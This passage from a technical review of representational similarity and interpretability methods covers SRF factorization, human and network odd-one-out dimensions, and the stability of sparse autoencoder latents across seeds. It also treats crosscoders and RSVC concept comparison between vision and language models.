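In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues gave the same task to VGG-16. They recorded the 4,096 activations in its second-to-last layer for 24,102 photographs of the 1,854 objects. For each of 20 million random triplets of images, they computed the inner product of each pair's activations and counted the image outside the most similar pair as the network's odd one out.

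They then fitted loadings to these choices and, separately, to 4.7 million human choices. Each fit began with 150 dimensions and dropped those that applied to too few objects, which left 70 for the network and 68 for people. The network's dimensions accounted for 84% of the variance in the similarities between images. Twelve participants labelled the dimensions, and two experts judged whether each was mainly visual, mainly semantic or mixed. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, such as "food-related". Many more of the network's dimensions were visual or mixed, such as "round" or "green and organic".

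The human and network similarity matrices agreed moderately, with an RSA score of 0.55, but the score could not have revealed this difference. Experts assigned the categories by looking at images, but an independent check with a text model found a similar visual bias.

### Similarity-based representation factorization

The odd-one-out model requires individual choices. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* introduces a more general method, SRF, which needs only a symmetric table of non-negative similarities. For a chosen number of dimensions, it looks for the non-negative W that minimizes

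½‖M ⊙ (K − WWᵀ)‖²

The table M has 1 for every measured similarity and 0 for every missing one, so missing entries don't affect the fit. The algorithm keeps a complete working copy of K. It alternates between adjusting W to fit the copy and updating the copy, moving the measured entries towards the data and filling the missing ones from WWᵀ. Different random starting points can lead to different solutions, so the researchers ran the algorithm 30 times on each dataset and kept the most typical result.

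If a network's activations are never negative, K can contain their inner products. Otherwise the researchers use an RBF kernel with width σ set to 0.4 times the median distance. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), which factorises the similarity matrices of many networks, notes that this kernel never gives negative similarities. Both kinds of similarity depend only on inner products or distances, so rotating the layer doesn't change the table that SRF receives.

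With this σ, half of all pairs have a similarity of 0.04 or less. These near-zero values could narrow down the possible solutions, as exact zeros do in the four-input example, but they can also hide shared properties. In the original layer with a colour unit and a shape unit, two inputs that share one property would have a similarity of 0.04, and two that share none would have 0.002. K would be almost an identity matrix, and the four dimensions would correspond to the four individual inputs instead of red, blue, circle and square. Large datasets contain many closer pairs, so their dimensions can cover whole groups of inputs, but with this kernel they may still be more likely to match tight clusters than properties shared across clusters.

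### Choosing the number of dimensions

Too few dimensions merge different properties, while too many split them or fit noise. A natural way to choose the number is to hide some similarities, fit W to the rest, and see which number of dimensions best predicts the hidden ones. This test can fail to reject a model with too many dimensions, because the remaining entries may already determine the hidden ones. For example, if K has a single dimension, K₂₃ must equal K₁₂K₁₃/K₁₁. With K₁₁ = 1, K₁₂ = 2 and K₁₃ = 3, the hidden K₂₃ must be 6, and a model with more dimensions can predict that value just as well.

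SRF therefore discards some of the similarities before the test begins. For each dataset, it estimates the smallest share of entries that preserves at least 90% of the main structure of K, and uses about that share for training in each of five rounds. For the image model CLIP, the share was 71%, or about 1.2 million similarities. The researchers discarded only about 11% of the entries beforehand and hid another 18% or so in each round. Without noise, about 73,000 well-placed entries would be enough to determine a matrix of that size with 40 dimensions, so it isn't clear that discarding 11% solves the problem.

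Simulations provide better support. The researchers generated similarity matrices from known non-negative dimensions, varying the overlap between dimensions, the amount of noise and the number of missing entries. SRF estimated the number of dimensions more accurately than two standard methods, the scree test and parallel analysis. It also recovered the dimensions well when overlap was low or moderate, even with some noise, but less well as the dimensions became more diffuse. Filling in missing entries before the fit gave worse results than leaving them out. But because the matrices came from the same additive model that SRF assumes, the simulations don't test how well it works when similarity depends on interactions between properties.

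The researchers also argue that a slightly wrong number of dimensions does little harm. They prove a lower bound on the error in W. For a fit with 80 dimensions instead of 40, the bound is about 4% of W's squared size, but a lower bound doesn't rule out a large error.

### Testing one property at a time

RSA can test whether a property shapes a system's similarities by correlating K with a second matrix in which only inputs with that property are similar, but the other properties lower the correlation. In the four-input example, the matrix for red has a 1 for the pair of red inputs and a 0 for the other five pairs. Its correlation with the corresponding entries of K is only 0.32, although the data contain no noise and red is one of the four properties that produced them. SRF would first separate the red dimension, whose correlation with the true property would be 1.

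To measure the advantage, the researchers generated matrices from four independent properties, added noise and counted how often each method detected the true properties. SRF detected them at much higher noise levels than RSA. The difference was even larger with dimensions that overlap and vary in strength, taken from human odd-one-out choices. To avoid inflating SRF's score by picking the best match after the fact, the researchers matched dimensions to properties using all the objects except the one being tested.

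The comparison still favoured SRF because the researchers gave it the true number of dimensions. They also did not test a regression that includes all the property matrices at once. That regression would separate the effects of the properties too, if an analyst could list the properties in advance.

### Results on people, brains and CLIP

The researchers applied SRF to human judgements, neural recordings and CLIP's image encoder. The table shows six of the datasets. "Reliability" measures how closely the dimensions from different random starts agreed on items the researchers did not use to match the dimensions.

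| Data | Items | Dimensions | Variance explained | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human arrangement of images | 92 | 2 | 0.67 | over 0.99 |
| Human ratings of animal pictures | 120 | 10 | 0.90 | over 0.99 |
| Human odd-one-out choices | 1,854 | 35 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| CLIP | 1,854 | 40 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Macaque inferior temporal cortex | 1,854 | 78 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| One person's brain scans | 9,841 | 78 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

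CLIP's dimensions included perceptual properties such as colour and semantic ones such as whether something is an animal. Their reliability is more informative than the variance they explain. In the black outline example, every solution explains all the variance, but different starting points would produce different dimensions. A reliability of 0.94 suggests that the solutions for CLIP's matrix vary much less than that, at least with 40 dimensions and this kernel.

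The low figure for odd-one-out choices probably reflects noise, since 4.7 million triplets provide only about eight judgements for each pair of objects. On new triplets, SRF's 35 dimensions predicted 63.97% of human choices, compared with 64.12% for the 66 dimensions fitted directly to individual choices. People agreed with one another on 67.67% of repeated triplets. Since 35 and 66 dimensions predict choices almost equally well, neither is the definitive number of dimensions in human object perception.

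SRF also handled a table of word associations in which only 1.27% of pairs had a positive association. It found 268 dimensions, and these predicted people's separate ratings of the words on nine properties, with correlations from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for pleasantness.

### From a dimension to a feature

People still have to name the dimensions SRF produces, usually by looking at the inputs with the highest loadings. This has the same risks as naming an SAE latent from its top examples. In VGG-16, for example, one dimension seemed to be about animals, but when Mahner and colleagues compared it with the corresponding human dimension, they found animals with very low loadings and cages and mesh with high ones. Heatmaps and synthetic images had appeared to confirm the labels of the network's dimensions. The SRF researchers also warn that extra dimensions can look meaningful even when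 they fit only noise.

The choice of inputs limits what any of these methods can find. CLIP's 40 dimensions come from one photograph of each of 1,854 objects. If a feature hardly varies across those photographs, it has almost no effect on K, however important it is on other inputs.

Even a correctly named dimension may have no causal role in the network. Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time from the fitted loadings and measured how the predicted odd-one-out choices changed. This showed which dimensions mattered most for the predicted choices, but it did not alter VGG-16 itself. They also changed the colour, shape and background of images, which can show what influences a dimension but not what effect the dimension has in the network.

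A causal test would need a direction in the network's activations. Mahner and colleagues fitted regressions from the layer's activations that explained at least 75% of the variance in every dimension, and these regressions provide candidate directions. Researchers could remove one of these directions from the activations, run the final layer and check whether the network's classifications change.

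## Comparing networks feature by feature

A similarity score can show that two networks differ, but not which features account for the difference. To find out, researchers can extract features from both networks and look for matching pairs. An unmatched feature may be one that only one network has learned, or it may result from the extraction method or a strict matching rule.

### From single units to groups

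Li and colleagues tried pairing single units in 2016. They found that networks trained from different random weights shared some core representations but not some rarer ones, according to *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018).

Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to groups of units. They represent each unit by its column of responses, z. A group X in one network matches a group Y in the other if every column z in X is within ε‖z‖ of some weighted sum of the columns in Y, and vice versa, where ε is a chosen tolerance. The next layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, so it could get the same information from either group.

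Comparing groups of units can find matches that comparing single units misses. In the example of the layer with a colour unit and a shape unit, neither unit matches a single unit in the copy rotated by 45 degrees. But colour equals (rotated unit 1 − rotated unit 2)/√2 and shape equals (rotated unit 1 + rotated unit 2)/√2, so the two layers match exactly when their units are compared as pairs.

Wang and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights and found very little similarity by subspace matching in almost all convolutional layers. Kornblith and colleagues later reported near-perfect layer matching with CKA. The two results are compatible because CKA only had to rank the right layer above the others, while a subspace match must reproduce nearly all of every unit's variation.

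### Pairing SAE latents

Researchers now more often compare SAE latents. If two SAEs are trained on the same layer, their decoder directions lie in the same space, so the cosine between two directions measures how similar they are.

Comparing latents by the cosine between their directions doesn't work across networks. The cosine is undefined for layers of different widths, and even layers of equal width have no natural correspondence between their axes. As shown earlier, rotating a layer and its SAE together leaves every latent's activations unchanged, but in a two-unit layer, a 90-degree rotation lowers the cosine between a latent's old and new directions to 0. Researchers therefore give both networks the same inputs and correlate the latents' activations. For language models, *SharedSAE* (2026) notes that this method requires both models to divide text into the same tokens and pairs only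 a minority of latents.

The number of pairs also depends on the rule used to pair latents. In this invented example, the entries are cosine similarities between the latents of two SAEs for the same layer.

| | Dogs (SAE 2) | Grass (SAE 2) | Vehicles (SAE 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dogs (SAE 1) | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Puppies (SAE 1) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Cars (SAE 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

A many-to-one rule matches each latent to its closest counterpart, even if another latent has the same one. A one-to-one rule uses each latent once and chooses the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm can find efficiently. In this example, the one-to-one rule pairs dogs with dogs, puppies with grass, and cars with vehicles.

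| Rule | Common at a threshold of 0.7 | Common at a threshold of 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many-to-one, starting from SAE 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Many-to-one, starting from SAE 2 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| One-to-one | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Some studies average each latent's best cosine instead of setting a threshold. The average is 0.83 when matching SAE 1's latents to SAE 2's, and 0.63 when matching SAE 2's to SAE 1's. Others, such as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), ignore the sign of the cosine. This is questionable for latents that can't be negative, because it counts two opposite directions as the same feature.

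The threshold seems to matter more than the matching rule. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that many-to-one and one-to-one matching selected almost the same latents, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1. Raising the threshold reduced the share of reproducible latents for every type of SAE they tried, though it didn't change which types were most stable. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also reports that pairing latents by direction or by activation gave the same ranking of methods on the image model CLIP.

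### Direction, activation and effect

Latents can agree in one respect and differ in another. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three measures. The first is the decoder cosine. The second is activation similarity,

ρ = E[f_j f_k] / √(E[f_j²] E[f_k²])

where f_j and f_k are the activations of two latents and E is the average over inputs. The third is causal similarity, which compares how the network's output changes when researchers remove each latent's contribution.

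They prove that the cosine similarity between two latents' directions can be completely independent of their activation similarity, even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. If one latent activates on dogs indoors and another on dogs outdoors, but both write the same direction, their cosine is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. Two latents that always activate together but write perpendicular directions have a cosine of 0 and an activation similarity of 1.

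If the later layers are linear and multiply activations by a matrix J, then

causal similarity = ρ × cos(J d_j, J d_k)

where d_j and d_k are the decoder directions. Suppose the output depends only on the sum of two units. Latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) that always activate together then have exactly the same effect, despite their perpendicular directions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how many matched pairs have matching effects as well as how many have a high cosine. In the image model DINOv2, the share with matching effects rose between layers 6 and 11.

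A latent may also have several partial counterparts. Suppose a general latent in one SAE corresponds to two specific latents in another. The two never activate together, and they account for 60% and 40% of the general latent's mean squared activation. Their activation similarities to the general latent are therefore √0.6 ≈ 0.77 and √0.4 ≈ 0.63. With a threshold of 0.7, only the first would count as a match, although the two together reproduce the general latent exactly.

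To handle such cases, Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport. They give each latent a weight proportional to its mean squared activation, then move one SAE's weights onto the other's. Each unit of weight moved between two latents adds 2(1 − ρ) to a total, which the method minimizes. Like soft matching, it can give a latent several partners. For one pair of latents that responded to "mom", "dad" and "my" in a tiny language model, 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. Whether the second SAE "has" the first latent and whether the first SAE has the second are therefore separate questions.

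They also measured which latents account for the differences between SAEs trained from different seeds. Across three language models and two SAE sizes, the weakest latents, with about 10% of the total weight, contributed 28 to 40% of the measured difference. The strongest, with about 50% of the weight, contributed 16 to 29%.

### The same data with different seeds

If SAEs recovered a network's true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, for one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers matched latents one-to-one across the two SAEs, once by encoder weights and once by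 decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared.

The cosine similarities fell into a high group and a low group, which means many of the unmatched latents weren't close to matching. Even across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their latents.

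Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, and their cosine similarity was about 0.1. A researcher who trained only one SAE could therefore miss an interpretable latent.

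Shared seeds can also make matching look too successful. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. An earlier study that matched latents across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 may therefore have found more pairs than it would have with SAEs started from different seeds.

To study stability in more detail, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they measured the share of the other SAEs that contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent stable if that share was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov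 and colleagues didn't require the encoders to agree.

The type of SAE made a large difference:

| SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

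L1 SAEs explain less variance than TopK SAEs at similar sparsity, so they may be more stable partly because they leave out the structure that is hardest to reproduce. But an L1 SAE with 91 active latents explained nearly as much variance as a TopK SAE with 32 and was still far more stable, so the training method matters too.

Removing stable latents also damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. They removed more to compensate for unstable latents activating less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The descriptions of unstable latents were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the descriptions of stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in only 4.1%, compared with 32.0% for stable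 latents.

The stable latents seem to depend on what GPT-2 learned, because most of them disappeared when SAEs were trained on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Some of the remaining latents still got high interpretability scores, so a high score does not show that a latent reflects something the model learned.

### Different axes for one subspace

An unstable latent's direction might be missing from the other SAEs, or the other SAEs might describe the same region of activation space with different axes. Suppose a set of activations forms a circle in a plane. One SAE could learn directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another could learn directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly with at most two active latents. For the point at 0 degrees, the first SAE activates one latent at strength 1, while the second activates its latents at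 60 and 300 degrees, each at strength 1. No direction in one SAE has a cosine above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so the share of common latents is zero. But both SAEs reconstruct the same circle, so the similarity matrices computed from their reconstructions are identical.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The directions of the unstable latents effectively spanned 59 to 65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The main subspace of the unstable latents in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable latents in other SAEs, although few individual directions recurred.

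Some of the overlap is expected because these subspaces are large. A random subspace with 60% of a layer's dimensions would capture about 60% of the variance in a typical set of directions. An experiment with known features provides clearer support. The researchers generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 80 with unrestricted directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the unrestricted features almost perfectly. The latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the SAEs found similar subspaces for them.

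This shows that crowded subspaces can make latents unstable, but the researchers acknowledge that crowding may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

### Curved sets of concepts

The circle is a simple case of a concept manifold, a curved set of activations along which a concept varies continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found such manifolds for weekdays, colours, temperatures, ages and years in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved activations gradually between the centres for Wednesday and Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the shape affects behaviour.

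They describe three ways an SAE could represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold and stays active throughout. In shattering, each latent covers its own section, so the latents rarely activate together. In dilution, many latents overlap, and no small group can reconstruct the manifold.

In artificial data with 48 known manifolds, which of these occurred depended on how many latents could be active. In Llama, five types of SAE mostly showed dilution. Reconstructing a manifold took far more latents than it had dimensions. On the manifold of calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, activating once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. The types of SAE also divided the weekday manifold along different boundaries.

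Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains why SAEs from different seeds disagree, since a manifold has many equally valid coverings. They did not compare seeds, so they have not tested this explanation.

If they are right, researchers should compare groups of latents, which they first have to find. Decoder cosines are a poor guide, because latents that cover distant parts of one shape can point in very different directions. The researchers instead fit an Ising model, a model from physics, to which latents are active together:

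p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

Here s_i is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, and h_i accounts for how often it activates. J_ij measures the remaining tendency of two latents to activate together or to exclude each other. Latents with strong connections of either kind form a group.

The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found a group that the researchers had not looked for, corresponding to the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The comparison with decoder cosines used only three manifolds with three latents each. The researchers consider the method a workaround because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

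### Atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* defends the opposite view, that a network has a definite set of individual features and SAEs find more of them as they grow. Its main new result concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. If the sparsity is right and the features occur in varied enough combinations, a dictionary of m latents that comes close to the best possible reconstruction must include feature i whenever

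p_i ≥ C × (sum of p_j over all features outside the m most common)

where p_i is how often feature i is active and C is a constant. Common features therefore come first. The guarantee is weak, though. If frequencies fall as 1/i² and C is 1, it covers only about 64 features in a dictionary of 4,096, though simulations recovered many more.

The theory predicts that the features in a small SAE should recur in larger ones, and that SAEs trained on different data should share the features common to both. The researchers tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. When the researchers matched latents by activation instead, the figures were 59.7%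 and 66.4%.

Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of directions matched. For principal components fitted to the same collections, at most 15% matched, with a median of 1%. SAE directions therefore depend less on the data than principal components do. Principal components are a fairly easy baseline to beat, because those with similar variances can rotate freely when the data change slightly.

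Another prediction is that general features lost through splitting or absorption should return in large enough SAEs. The researchers found that the latent for words beginning with "a" activated on 96% of inputs beginning with "ab" in an SAE with 512 latents, 24% in one with 2,048, and 95% in one with 131,072. But the dip disappeared when they allowed more active latents in the smaller SAEs, so excessive sparsity may have caused it, rather than size.

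The largest SAEs for the two models had about 11,000 latents in common, or 8% of each dictionary, at an activation correlation of 0.7, and 27,000 at 0.5. Shared latents included ones for trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and comments in source code. Since even SAEs trained on the same model learn different latents, 8% is probably an underestimate of how many features the two models share.

### What the two readings predict

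On one reading of this evidence, the shared geometry is the real object, and a set of latents is one possible description of it. On the other, a core of individual features exists, and the unmatched latents are mostly errors of the method. The two readings lead to different expectations:

| Test | Geometry is the real object | A stable core of features exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger SAEs with suitable sparsity | Latents for curved concepts keep changing with the seed | More features recur, with rare ones last |
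| Comparing groups of latents | Groups match where single latents don't | Most of the agreement is already visible in single latents |
| Training on different data | SAEs may divide the same shape differently | Features common in both datasets recur individually |

A large share of GPT-2 latents recur in almost every run, which supports the idea of a stable core, as do the matches across datasets. The subspaces of unstable latents also recur, which supports the geometric reading. More training didn't remove the instability. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

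Other results fit either reading. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs had a smaller share of latents in common. This seems to count against atomic features, but the number of recovered features could grow even as their share falls. The stability of L1 SAEs suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the method. But stability doesn't prove that latents are correct, because every run could merge the same two features. TopK SAEs were more stable when fewer latents could be active, but according to the atomic theory, this limit also causes features to merge.

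Supporters of atomic features also answer the evidence from manifolds by showing that small sets of SAE features can trace out curves for dates and colours. A shape can arise just from which features activate together, so finding a curve doesn't rule out atomic features.

The two readings may be right about different concepts. A topic such as trade tariffs could have its own direction, while the days of the week form a circle with no preferred axes. A direct test would train several large SAEs with different seeds on one model and check whether the latents for weekdays or years converge on the same directions. The tests of atomic features did not examine this. They varied size and data, and they used embedding models rather than the internal layers of a text generator.

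### One dictionary for two networks

Training a single dictionary for both networks avoids matching latents afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the best-known version, the crosscoder, in 2024. As *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes it, each network has its own encoder, and the crosscoder averages the two encoders' outputs and keeps only the largest values, producing one sparse code for each input. Two decoders then reconstruct the two networks' activations from this code, so every latent has a direction in each network, and the layers can have different widths.

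Researchers compare the lengths of these directions:

R_i = ‖d_i^A‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both networks use latent i, a value near 1 means that only network A does, and a value near 0 means that only network B does.

Crosscoder training favours shared latents because one active latent can reduce the error for both networks. A crosscoder may therefore miss features that only one network has. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) describes one remedy, which reserves some latents as shared from the beginning and gives them a sparsity penalty only 10 to 20% as large as the others'. The reserved latents can then represent what the networks have in common, leaving the others to represent the differences.

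Two networks can also share a latent without representing the same property. If every input is a red circle or a blue square, a crosscoder can use a single latent to reconstruct the activations of a network that represents only colour and another that represents only shape.

Universal SAEs also use one dictionary for several models, but researchers can apply them to one model at a time, which they can't do with crosscoders. *SharedSAE* goes further by fitting new models to a fixed dictionary. It claims only that the models tested can share a dictionary, not that they all contain the same features. That caution seems right, because each model's encoder and decoder can adapt to the dictionary.

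### Explaining a difference between two models

Another approach is to take the concepts of one model and test whether the other model's activations predict them. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, call their version RSVC. For each class of image, they cut the images into patches and factorize the first model's activations into ten non-negative concepts. This gives a table U₁ of how strongly each concept appears in each patch. They then use the second model's activations A₂ for the same patches to fit weights W that minimize

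(1/n)‖A₂W − U₁‖² + λ‖W‖₁

The last term favors predictions that use few units. The similarity score for a concept is the correlation between its predicted and actual strengths. A concept can score highly even if it has no one-to-one counterpart in the second model, so the result doesn't depend on how a second dictionary divides up the space.

The researchers first tested RSVC on a difference they had created. They trained two networks to classify birds and added a small pink square to some images. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of images of the common eider, a duck, so it helped identify the species. For the other, it appeared on half of all images regardless of species. Both networks reached about 34% accuracy on the test images. However, RSVC found a concept for the pink square in the first network that the second couldn't predict, with a similarity near zero. Two other concepts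 had high similarity, so the method located the difference instead of only lowering an overall score.

For models trained on ordinary photographs, most concepts had a similarity above 0.6, but some concepts with low similarity contributed a lot to a model's decisions. To check that these differences mattered, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced a concept's actual strengths with the other model's predictions and ran the final classifier. Lower similarity led to larger changes in the output for important concepts but made no difference for unimportant ones.

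Two models may give their highest values for a concept to the same images but differ on the rest, so the images that most strongly activate the concept can fail to show where the models disagree. RSVC therefore also shows the patches where the prediction was much too high or much too low. One ResNet-50 concept responded to hands lifting barbells. Predictions of its values from a small vision transformer were too high for weight plates and gym equipment and too low for people. The researchers infer that the transformer has no feature for hands lifting weights.

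That inference is plausible, but the transformer could still represent the concept in another layer or in a form that linear prediction can't recover. The concept also comes from one factorization of ResNet-50's activations, and a factorization with a different number of concepts might have separated the hands from the barbells.
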